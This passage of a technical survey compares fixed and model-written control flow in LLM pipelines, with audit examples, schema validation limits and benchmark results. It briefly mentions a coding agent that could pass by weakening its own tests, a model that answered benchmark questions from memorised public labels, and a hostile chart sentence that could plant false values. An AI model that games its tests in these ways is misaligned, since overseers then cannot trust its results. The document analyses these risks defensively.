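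CoRun ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so an answer sampled at a higher temperature also repeats if the request has the same seed. If a developer gives each vote on a leaf its own fixed seed (1 for the first, 2 for the second, and so on), the votes can differ from each other, and the whole set still repeats on the next run with the same model, software and hardware.

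## Auditing a run, and wrong answers that pass every check

A recorded run lets an auditor repeat a decision exactly, whether or not the decision was right. In an appendix, Trooskens and colleagues print a small health insurance workflow that shows how much such a record can settle. A patient needs the insurer's approval for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A model reads the patient's chart and extracts four fields:

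- whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes (yes or no)
- the latest A1C value, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months (a number)
- the body mass index, or BMI (a number)
- whether an earlier treatment, usually a cheaper one, has failed (yes or no)

Fixed code does the rest. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
facts = extract(chart)                        # the only model call
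if facts.a1c and not 3 < facts.a1c < 20:
    return human_review("suspicious A1C")
if facts.diabetes:
    decision, reason = "approved", "diabetes"
elif facts.bmi >= 30 and facts.treatment_failed:
    decision, reason = "approved", "BMI and failed treatment"
else:
    decision, reason = "denied", "criteria not met"
log(decision, version="v1.0")
return decision, reason
```

### What the log establishes

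Trooskens and colleagues describe this design as fully auditable because each decision traces to particular lines of code. How far an auditor gets depends on what the program saves:

| What the record holds | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| The decision and the version of the code | Which set of rules applied, and the outcome |
| Also the four values and the reason | Which rule fired, and on which values |
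| Also the chart, the prompt and the model version | What the model received, so that a person can compare the values with the chart |

The log line in the printed code saves only the decision and the version, as in the first row. The rule depends on three facts: diabetes, a BMI of at least 30, and a failed treatment. Five of the eight possible combinations lead to approval, so a reader can't tell from the entry "approved, v1.0" why the patient got the drug. The program returns the reason to whoever requested the decision but leaves it out of the log.

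The log also omits cases with a suspicious A1C value, because the program returns before it reaches the log line. The version label, "v1.0", is typed in by hand, so it becomes wrong if a developer edits the rule and forgets to update the label. A fingerprint computed from the code would prevent that.

The workflow runs on Temporal, so some of the missing information, the four values, remains in the event history for as long as the insurer keeps it. An auditor can rerun the rule on these values, but someone has to open the chart to check whether it supports them.

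### A family history that becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a chart contains the line "Family history of type 2 diabetes (mother, brother)", and the model mistakes this for a diagnosis of the patient.

| Field | What the chart supports | What the model returns | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | No | Yes | Is it yes or no? Passes |
| A1C | 5.4% | 5.4 | Is it between 3 and 20? Passes |
| BMI | 27 | 27 | Is it a number? Passes |
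| Earlier treatment failed | No | No | Is it yes or no? Passes |

The rule approves the drug and gives diabetes as the reason. With the correct value, it would have denied the request. The code worked as written, and a replay with the recorded values approves the drug again. A hostile sentence in the chart could have produced the same false value.

Errors of this kind are well known in clinical text. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, false positives often came from complicated negations, such as a patient denying a family history of heart disease but mentioning a grandfather's heart attack. The model also produced false negatives, sometimes missing diabetes when a note mentioned regular use of metformin, a common diabetes drug, without naming the disease. In the insurance workflow, missing a diagnosis this way could deny a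 drug to a patient who qualifies for it.

*irAE-GPT*, a study of side effects of cancer treatment, manually reviewed 261 notes with apparent false positives. In 44 of them, the event was hypothetical or uncertain, or did not concern the patient. *MedError* sorted 1,187 extraction errors from clinical notes into 25 classes. The three most frequent were negation, exclusions, and facts that a note only implies.

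### The declared check and the printed check

The insurance workflow starts from a written specification, which a model turns into code. The specification contains one range check, that the BMI must lie between 10 and 100. The printed code omits this check and instead has the A1C check, which is not in the specification.

The exchange matters because the rule uses the BMI but not the A1C value. Suppose the model returns a patient's weight of 112 kilograms as the BMI. If an earlier treatment has failed, the printed code approves the drug, while the declared check would have stopped the run. The extraction step might still contain the check, since the appendix shows the call to that step but not its code.

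The A1C check also misses a value of zero, which is impossible in a living patient. The condition `if facts.a1c` is probably there to skip the check when the value is missing, but Python also treats zero as false, so a zero skips the check too.

The four validation stages that Trooskens and colleagues describe might not find the missing BMI check. The last stage compares the program's outputs with known correct ones. If all the test patients have a plausible BMI, the program gives the same outputs with or without the check. To find the omission, someone would have to include a test patient with an implausible BMI or compare the specification with the code line by line.

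Even the declared check would accept a weight of 95 kilograms as a BMI. Comparing fields could catch more errors. An A1C of 5.4% is below 6.5%, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes, so the code could send any chart with a reported diagnosis and a low A1C to a person for review. This would have caught the family history error. It would also flag the charts of some patients who do have diabetes, because treatment can lower A1C.

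### Why a schema cannot catch a false answer

A schema check looks at the answer alone, while the truth of the answer also depends on the chart:

```
well-formed:  check(answer)
true:         compare(answer, chart)
```

`check` never receives the chart, so if it accepts "Diabetes: yes" for a patient who has diabetes, it also accepts that answer for a patient who doesn't. A stricter schema can exclude only answers that would be wrong for every chart, such as a BMI of 250.

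In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answers with the correct one. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values matched exactly. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

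These figures overstate how often the models were wrong. "United States" counts as an error if the expected value is "American", and at least one schema has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, which is very unlikely to match word for word. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score rises to 86.9%. Singh and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. But in some errors, the model added information that was not in the source. One text supported "country music artist", and the model answered "American country music artist", which passes any check that the value is text.

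Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, found the same gap in office work. They ran five business tasks through six Python set-ups, for 5,400 runs. In three of the set-ups, nearly every answer followed the schema, and the average quality score was between 0.91 and 0.94. Many well-formed answers still fell below the quality threshold, mostly when the task was to extract fields from documents or answer questions about company policy. An automatic scorer flagged these answers and people have yet to review them, so some flags may be mistakes.

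Shapiro and colleagues also cite measurements in which strict format constraints raised both the share of valid answers and the share that were valid but wrong. This can leave an auditor worse off, because a malformed answer stops the program or triggers a new attempt. The insurance workflow allows three extraction attempts, but a well-formed wrong answer never triggers a second one.

### Four ways to compare the values with the chart

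The model can return a quotation from the chart with each value. Code can then search the chart for the quotation and reject the value if the words aren't there. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. For example, the words "type 2 diabetes" are in the chart, but they come directly after "Family history of". The code should save the whole sentence around the quotation so a reviewer can spot the error in a few seconds. A "no" is harder to support, since no single passage proves that a diagnosis is absent. Quotations also don't seem to be enough by themselves. Shapiro and colleagues required them for the policy questions, one of the two tasks in which well-formed answers were flagged most often.

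People can also read a random sample of the charts. If 1% of approvals rest on a false value, a sample of 300 approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Denials need their own sample, because a missed diagnosis shows up only there. Sampling measures the error rate but leaves most errors in place. If the insurer checks 300 of its 30,000 decisions, about 99% of the wrong ones remain uncorrected.

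Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* compared a model with human reviewers at two hospital systems. At the first, the model had 21 false positives and 2 false negatives. At the second, 35 answers initially counted as false positives turned out to be the reviewers' errors. In *irAE-GPT*, 22 of the apparent false positives were real side effects that the human annotators had overlooked. Auditors should therefore recheck the chart when the model and a reviewer disagree.

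A third option is to have a second model extract the same data and a person decide whenever the two differ. Suppose each model gets the diabetes field wrong on 5% of charts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Of 1,000 charts, about 67 would go to a person, and about 17 false values would get through because both models made the same mistake, compared with 50 if only one model were used. Asking opposite questions, as Gorbett and colleagues did to expose shared errors, may help further. Here the second question would be whether only the patient's relatives have diabetes.

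Finally, the pipeline can let the model decline to answer. The diabetes field in the specification allows only yes or no, but if it also allowed "unclear", the code could pass those cases to a person. This looks suited to some of the errors in clinical studies. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* reports 21 false positives in 864 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically where the text was vague. But a model that confidently misreads a family history will not choose "unclear". The extraction task of Shapiro and colleagues included a confidence field and an error state, and it was the other task in which well-formed answers were often flagged.

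### Right decisions for wrong reasons

A false value can also lead to a correct decision. Suppose a patient has a BMI of 34, an earlier treatment has failed, and the model wrongly reports diabetes. The code correctly approves the drug, but for the wrong reason. An auditor who checks only whether the decisions are correct will miss the error.

This is a known problem in neurosymbolic learning, where a neural network supplies concepts and fixed logical rules derive the conclusion from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses "reasoning shortcuts", where a system achieves high accuracy using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

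*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data show only whether the car should stop, so the network can learn to report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and every decision is still right. If someone then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the decisions can become wrong. In an emergency with a pedestrian ahead, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the car drives on.

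*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a network learns to read digits from pairs of images, one showing a 1 and the other a 2, and the only feedback is that the sum must be 3. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 still gets every sum right. Adding a pair of 1s to the training data would expose the swap, because the network would report a sum of 4. However, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, correct final answers do not guarantee that a network has learned the intended concepts.

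The model in the insurance workflow did not learn from past approvals, so these results do not apply directly. They become relevant if a developer keeps adjusting the extraction prompt until the decisions match past ones. The insurance rule has the same either-or form as the rule for the car. For patients with a high BMI and a failed treatment, the diabetes value has no effect on the decision, so only decisions about other patients can reveal that the value is wrong. If the insurer later stops covering the drug for weight loss alone, the false diabetes diagnoses will start causing wrong approvals.

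A test set for this workflow should therefore list the correct value of every field, not just the correct decision. These labels are expensive. According to the 2025 overview, developers usually don't have them, and reasoning shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without them.

### A free region with a fixed exit check

Mandl and colleagues let the model vary freely inside a region of the process instead of confining it to small leaf calls. The model may choose its own steps, call tools and produce different drafts. At the end of the region, an exit check with conditions fixed in advance determines whether the result takes effect.

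Let π(y) be the list of properties of a result y that later steps use, and C the exit conditions. Process-equivalence (≡) and acceptance then have short definitions:

```
y ≡ y′     if and only if   π(y) = π(y′)
accept y   if and only if   π(y) satisfies C
```

Their example is a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers) with a particular error code. The properties include test results, security findings and the files that the agent changed, but not variable names or comments. There are seven exit conditions:

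- Tests confirm that the service rejects invalid numbers with the right code.
- All the older tests still pass.
- The change adds no software library from outside an approved list.
- The service's public interface stays the same.
- A code scanner finds no new problem of medium or higher severity.
- The agent changed files only in the payments folder.
- The acceptance tests are unchanged.

The last condition, together with restricted write access, stops the agent from passing by weakening its own tests. Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs. The first meets all seven conditions and takes effect. The second works but uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. The third has different code from the first but the same relevant properties, so the two are process-equivalent.

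For each run, the system saves the starting state, the path the model took, the results of the checks and the accepted final state. It also saves the conditions, the prompt, the model version and the settings. An auditor can then reconstruct why a result took effect without rerunning the model. For the insurance workflow, this record would include the chart, the four values and the outcome of every check, which the printed log leaves out.

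How much freedom the model should have depends on how easily someone can check the result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Wide region, automatic acceptance | Acceptance with sampling or later review |
| Irreversible | Narrow region, strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model during the run |

The coding task belongs in the left column, because running tests takes much less work than writing the code. It also fits the leaf principle poorly, because nobody knows beforehand which files the agent will have to read. The insurance task starts in the right column. To confirm that a patient does not have diabetes, a reviewer has to read the whole chart, which is as much work as the extraction itself. A quotation moves approvals based on a diagnosis towards the left column, because the reviewer can check one sentence, but denials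 stay in the right column.

An exit check would catch the family history error only if its conditions included a comparison with the chart. Process-equivalence doesn't help either, since ten runs that all misread the same line are equivalent. Mandl and colleagues admit that the check cannot make up for an important property missing from its list. In their example, the requirement does not specify whether the service should accept IBANs in lowercase letters, so a run that accepts them and a run that rejects them can both pass.

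Mandl and colleagues have no general method for choosing the properties, and they have not tested their design guidelines in practice. Several coding tools already have similar checks. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes. But some tools let a second model approve actions, which makes the check variable. Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check is reliable enough.

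The two approaches overlap more than they conflict. Mandl and colleagues' first guideline is to use a model only where ordinary code is not enough, and a leaf-only pipeline can also have an exit check. The approaches differ over work whose steps nobody can specify in advance, which the leaf principle excludes but Mandl and colleagues allow if the result is easy to check.

### What the law requires of the log

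The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that such systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes:

- finding situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
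- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record the time of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the developer must work out which events serve the three purposes.

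The insurance workflow comes from the United States. In Europe, whether it counted as high-risk under the AI Act would depend on who ran it. The high-risk list on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page includes systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. For private health insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, that does not include checking whether a health insurance claim is valid. A private insurer's approval of a drug looks similar to such a check, although it comes before the treatment. The same page exempts systems that only summarise medical reports for a case handler who must review the information before deciding. The insurance workflow would not qualify for this exemption, because it approves the drug without a person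 making the decision.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this list of uses. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Once the duties apply, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Data protection law matters here because a log with sentences from a patient's chart contains health data.

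If the workflow did count as high-risk, the printed log would probably be inadequate, because nobody could use a list of decisions and version numbers to find the charts that the model misread. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each model call so that developers can identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. The record that Mandl and colleagues propose would do this.

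The log may still not be enough where people share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs and version numbers do not explain failures in which nobody was clearly responsible or a reviewer did not really exercise oversight. For a case with a suspicious A1C value, the log would also have to show who reviewed the case, what that person saw and what they decided.

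A complete log of the family history case could satisfy Article 12 even though the approval was wrong, because the article requires the decision to be traceable, not correct. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. One of those people would have to read the chart to find this error.

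## Fixed against model-written control flow in experiments

An auditor can trace every decision in a fixed pipeline, but the pipeline is still a poor choice if it answers far fewer questions correctly than a model that plans its own work. In the most direct comparison, Roy and colleagues tested λ-RLM against the open loop it replaces, in which the model writes the control code itself.

### λ-RLM against the open loop

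The experiment used nine open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). Each model did four kinds of task:

- a needle search, which means finding one planted fact in a long text
- counting questions from the OOLONG benchmark, like the one in the printed λ-RLM trace
- listing all pairs of users who meet a condition
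- questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens

λ-RLM scored higher than the open loop in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Roy and colleagues give its average accuracy as 45.5%, against 26.1% for the open loop. It was also faster in all 36 combinations. A run took 49 seconds on average instead of 193, because λ-RLM carries out a finished plan once, while the open loop may need 5 to 12 turns.

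The two accuracy averages do not match the 36 individual scores in the same paper, which average 44.9% and 30.6%. That reduces the gain from 19 points to 14. The largest discrepancy is in the needle search. The paper gives the open loop an average of 17.0% there, but its nine scores average 26.6%. The nine scores for direct model calls average 16.8%, so the wrong row may have gone into the calculation. This table uses the individual scores, in percent:

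| Task | Open loop | λ-RLM | Gain | Gain as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle search | 26.6 | 36.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 54.4 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Code repositories | 37.0 | 42.6 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| All | 30.6 | 44.9 | 14.3 | 19.4 |

The gain is largest for pairs, where λ-RLM forms the pairs in fixed code. In the open loop, the model has to write that code itself, and the smallest Qwen model scored 4.2%, compared with 34.8% in λ-RLM.

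### Weak models, strong models and code repositories

Roy and colleagues sort the models into three groups by strength. Averaging their scores within each group gives this pattern:

| Models | Open loop | λ-RLM | Gain | Comparisons λ-RLM won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12.3 | 32.5 | 20.2 | 12 of 12 |
| Medium | 31.9 | 48.4 | 16.4 | 11 of 12 |
| Strong | 47.6 | 53.8 | 6.2 | 6 of 12 |

The strong group includes Codestral, which at 22 billion parameters is smaller than every model in the medium group. It specialises in writing code, the skill the open loop needs most. So the table partly compares models by coding ability as well as by size.

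With Llama 405B, the largest model, the open loop scored higher than λ-RLM on three of the four tasks, averaging 59.4% to 55.7% on those three. λ-RLM had the higher average over all four because it led by 22 points on the fourth task, pairs.

On the code repositories, all three strong models and Llama 70B scored 2.6 to 6.4 points higher when they wrote their own strategy. Roy and colleagues attribute this to methods that their combinators cannot express, such as splitting files at function boundaries or rereading a file. That is plausible, but the test had only 23 questions, so each was worth about 4 points, and all the models answered the same 23.

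They also conclude that structure can substitute for model size, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 35.7% with λ-RLM and Llama 70B reached 36.1% with the open loop. But Llama 70B reached 49.9% with λ-RLM, so a developer who can afford the larger model still gains a lot by using it.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out which parts matter, Roy and colleagues changed them one by one and ran the counting task again with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

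| Version | Accuracy | Change | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full λ-RLM | 48.3% | | 62 |
| No filter before the leaf calls | 46.8% | −1.5 | 74 |
| The model merges the leaf answers | 43.6% | −4.7 | 108 |
| Task type always "classify" | 41.2% | −7.1 | 65 |
| Random number of pieces, from 2 to 100 | 31.5% | −16.8 | 89 |
| The model writes free code | 24.1% | −24.2 | 242 |

The last row repeats the open loop's result from the main experiment. The open loop replaces the planner, the task menu and the combinators all at once, so this row does not isolate the effect of any of them. The row on merging is more informative. Code adds up counts exactly, and giving the job to the model made the system less accurate and much slower.

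λ-RLM's run took 12 seconds longer without the filter, which is odd because its plan for counting tasks contains no filter to remove. Either the tested program differed from the published plan, or run times vary a good deal by chance.

These tests used one of the weakest models. The main experiment tested free code with stronger models on the same task. Qwen3-235B scored 12 points lower with the open loop, while Llama 405B scored 2 points higher.

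### How far to trust the scores

The tests are small, with 100 needle searches, 50 counting questions, 20 pair queries and 23 questions about code. Roy and colleagues ran each configuration twice and averaged the results. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. The gain on pair queries is far larger than chance would explain and appears in all nine models. The seven losses, of 2 to 6 points each, are small enough that some could be due to chance.

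The scores for direct calls are a bigger worry because they are much lower than other tests would suggest. Llama 70B found the needle 22.6% of the time, averaged over texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the key lookups by Xu and colleagues, the previous version of that model made no mistakes up to 32,000 tokens. A model that did the same here and failed on every longer text would still average 60% over the five lengths. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, without a recursive system, scored 87% on RULER, a set of long-text tests, though that model is newer.

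Roy and colleagues' counting scores look low too. They report 12.5% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 31.2% for the one with 32 billion. Do, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, measured 34% for a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters on OOLONG texts of 64,000 tokens. The difference may be partly because Roy and colleagues gave the 8-billion model a window of 32,000 tokens and either cut longer texts or counted them as failures. This does not explain the low needle scores of the models with larger windows.

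The reported scores also conflict with the published λ-RLM program, which sends any text that fits the context window to the model in a single call. Five of the nine models had windows of 128,000 tokens, so on most of the listed text lengths λ-RLM should have behaved like a direct call. Yet on pairs, Llama 405B scored 64.3% with λ-RLM and 0.2% with a direct call. This gap is possible only if nearly all the texts were too long for the window, or if the tested program split texts that the published one would have sent whole.

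λ-RLM and the open loop used the same models, so a faulty set-up would have hurt both. It could have hurt them unequally, though, since a model that works badly has more chances to go wrong when it also writes the program. The direction of the result is credible for weak models. The size of the gain needs a repetition by someone else.

### Function calls and invoices

Trooskens and colleagues tested a related design, published in April 2026, that they call compiled AI. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, the company that develops it. Their definition has three conditions:

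- The model writes the workflow once, before the first transaction.
- No model call decides what happens next during a run. A call may still do a narrow job such as reading a field, with a trigger and a schema that the program fixes in advance.
- Every program passes four validation stages before use: security, syntax, execution and accuracy. If a stage fails, the model gets the error and writes the code again.

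The first test used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which a system must choose a function and fill in its arguments from a request in plain English. The programs completed 384 of them. The programs for the other 16 passed the syntax check and the trial run but gave wrong outputs, which only the accuracy stage caught. A team without known answers to compare against would have put those 16 programs into use.

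Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while a direct call used 552 tokens per request, so the program uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. But Trooskens and colleagues compiled each of the 400 tasks separately. The test therefore measures how often the model can write a passing program, and gives little evidence of how well one program handles many different requests. Trooskens and colleagues also report that passing programs ran with 100% reliability, which is expected when a deterministic program is rerun on the same input.

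The second test used 5,680 scanned invoices with many layouts and errors in the scanned text. Here some steps need a model, because no simple rule finds the customer's name on every invoice.

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Fixed workflow with confined model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| One direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
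| LangChain (agent framework) | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 s |
| AutoGen (agent framework) | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |

Confining the model did not worsen results on the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, and the fixed workflow did best on the individual items. All the methods with a model used Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison of times is less clear. The fixed workflow's median was 2.7 seconds, but its mean was 10.3 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries and the slowest took three minutes.

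Invoices suit the principle well because they are usually short, the list of fields is the same every time, and nobody has to decide during the run what to read next.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba tested their expert-written programs on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel-planning requests. A plan must meet the user's requirements, such as a budget, and follow common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city. The program enforces many of the rules and calls Claude Sonnet 4 only for choices within them, such as which restaurant to pick. It produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of the requests. A multi-agent planner from Google reached 18.00%, and ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, reached 10.40%.

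Qiu and colleagues tested whether the fixed program's advantage came from rules the other systems never saw. They wrote all its rules out in plain language, put them into the prompts of three other systems, and ran 100 tasks. The fixed program scored 37.2, the Google planner 24.5 and ReAct 17.0. So most of the advantage remained when every system had the same information.

Several of the numbers do not fit together, however:

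- The paper describes a test on 1,000 requests, averaged over three runs. No such average rounds to 35.56%, but 64 out of 180 does, and the benchmark has a smaller validation set of exactly 180 requests. The Google planner's 18.00% fits 1,000 requests and does not fit 180, so the two scores may come from different sets.
- The paper counts 11 violations of common-sense rules by the fixed program. But only 54.44% of its plans met all these rules, which would mean at least 455 violations in 1,000 plans.
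- The scores in the 100-task test are supposed to be the average share of rules that each plan satisfied. By that measure, ReAct had already scored about 62 in the main test without any extra rules, so a score of 17.0 with the rules in its prompt must measure something else.

The direction of the result makes sense, but these figures are too unreliable to show how large the effect is. The program also broke more of the users' explicit requirements than the Google planner did (336 against 265). Qiu and colleagues say that they concentrated on the common-sense rules and could add checks for the others.

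In two further tests, the fixed program solved 57% of 30 simulated science experiments and 97% of 134 household tasks, while ReAct solved 43% and 91%. Both systems failed on the science tasks that required discovering something no fixed procedure could anticipate.

### Computer use in 15 steps

Qi and colleagues support their argument against model orchestrators with an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A program runs the agent's loop and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgements. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, they report a success rate of 86.8% with at most 15 steps. The same model without the program scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best other system scored 80.4%.

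The paper never defines a step. If one step of the program includes several model calls or mouse actions, while one step of another agent is a single action, the figures of 15 and 100 steps are not comparable. Both are also upper limits, not the number of steps a typical task took. The comparison therefore does not show that fixed control flow needs fewer actions.

The overall scores are not comparable either. Qi and colleagues built their agent for three of the benchmark's areas, and its 86.8% covers only those. No single weighting of the three areas reproduces the overall scores of the other systems, which probably cover the whole benchmark. The scores by area are a fairer comparison:

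| Area | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model in the fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Tasks across several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

The gain is still 8 to 20 points with the same model. But the other figures come from a public leaderboard. Qi and colleagues also wrote their program for these areas, so some of the gain may come from task knowledge built into the program.

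### A strong model with a ready-made loop

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) fixed only part of the control flow and tested this design with a stronger model. LCM, short for Lossless Context Management, keeps the full record of a session in a database and gives the model summaries of the older parts. Ehrlich and Blackman's company, Voltropy, makes the coding agent Volt.

Volt also has a tool called LLM-Map. The model names a file of items, a question to ask about each item, and a schema for the answers. Ordinary code then makes a separate model call for each item, 16 at a time, checks the answers against the schema and retries the failures. The model no longer writes the loop, but it still decides when to use the tool and writes the script that adds up the results.

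They compared Volt with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model decides how to split a long file. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for simple subtasks. On OOLONG counting questions with 8,000 to 1 million tokens, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, while Opus 4.6 without an agent averaged 45.6. Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led at every longer length, by 10 points at 256,000 tokens, 13 at 512,000 and 4 at 1 million.

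Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the quiz questions and answered from memory. In one Claude Code run, it matched all 3,182 questions to the labels in the public dataset. Ehrlich and Blackman left out the tasks where the model's reasoning showed this. With those tasks included, Volt's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.3.

Counting labelled questions is also an ideal task for such a tool, because each question can have its own model call and code can do the rest. Still, the result shows that a ready-made loop can help a strong model that can write its own.

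*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 56% with an open loop on questions about several documents. Adding a shared record of findings and a common queue of subtasks raised the score to 64% and slightly lowered the cost. The model still wrote its own code, so this result supports organised coordination more than fixed control flow.

### Teaching a model to write better control flow

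Developers can also train the model to write better programs. In November 2026, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* tested this on eight long-text benchmarks with two open models, the weaker Qwen3-30B and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its input and carries out its actions. Here it was the open loop, which gave these average scores:

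| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Open loop, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Open loop, rewarded for success on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Open loop, rewarded for success on invented tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Open loop, trained on example runs | not tested | 58.5 |

Without training, the open loop lowered the weaker model's score by 7 points and raised the stronger one's by 16. This agrees with the λ-RLM results, in which the open loop suited models that could program well.

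To produce the example runs in the last row, Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed each family of tasks, proposed a program to solve them, and generated practice tasks that the same program would solve. The smaller model used these programs as hints, and the runs that passed a check became training data. Some practice tasks used ready-made answers in place of real sub-calls, because the aim was to teach the main model how to divide the work.

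The training also made the runs shorter and more regular. The average number of turns fell from 18.4 to 6.5, and the share of runs that reached the 40-turn limit fell from a third to 1.1%. So training can remove most of the runaway behaviour that λ-RLM rules out by design, although the remaining runs still need a limit. The practice tasks imitated the families of tasks in the final test, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work. The study did not include a pipeline with fixed control flow.

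Another experiment chained four tasks so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. The trained model solved the whole chain 55% of the time. Hinting that it should start a fresh run for the remaining tasks lowered this to 47%, but training on examples of that strategy raised it to 78%. A programmer who knew about the chain could have written a loop that starts a fresh run for each task. The model needed training on the strategy to follow it well, and even then it could deviate from it.

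### Does structure matter less as models improve?

These results may mean that fixed control flow makes up for a weakness in models that is disappearing. In the λ-RLM experiment, the average gain fell from 20 points for weak models to 6 for strong ones. In the travel test, the fixed program beat the best competitor by 18 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ehrlich and Blackman, who build such structure themselves, write that the case for it may weaken as models learn to write correct and efficient code for handling their own memory.

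The tests differ in difficulty as well as in models, which makes the trend less clear. Opus 4.6 is far stronger than any model in the λ-RLM experiment. It did equally well with or without the ready-made loop on short texts, but the loop helped a lot on texts of half a million tokens. Fixed control flow may therefore still help a stronger model, but only on longer or harder tasks.

None of these experiments compares the two designs on the strongest models of late 2026. The November study includes GPT-6 Astra in the open loop as a reference but does not run it with fixed control flow.

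The other reading is that average accuracy was never the main reason for fixing the control flow. λ-RLM's call count and stopping guarantee hold for both weak and strong models, under the assumptions in their proofs. Qi and colleagues also intend their argument against model orchestrators to apply to models of any strength.

Alibaba's use of a program by Qiu and colleagues shows how useful such a guarantee can be. The program investigates servers that run out of memory. This requires a heap dump, a copy of everything in a program's memory, and making the copy freezes the program, which any connected users notice. The code therefore refuses to make the copy until the server has stopped receiving traffic. Before this rule, about six incidents per quarter involved a heap dump on a server in use. Afterwards there were none. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, not results from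 a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is simple enough to explain them. A smarter model might still make the mistake once a year, but the check in the code prevents it whatever the model suggests.

Average scores show which design gives more right answers, while the guarantees concern the worst run. The effect of the guarantees on accuracy changes with better models. Fixed control flow raised accuracy for a weak model in the λ-RLM experiment but lowered it by about 6 points for Llama 405B on code repositories. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad run can do. A bad run does less harm when a programmer asking about a codebase can discard it than when a payment system makes a transfer it may be unable to reverse.

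### Programs that a model writes once

A developer can get some of both advantages by letting a model write the control code before the run and freezing it once people or tests have approved it. The model can choose a strategy that suits the task, such as splitting a repository by function, and every later run follows it.

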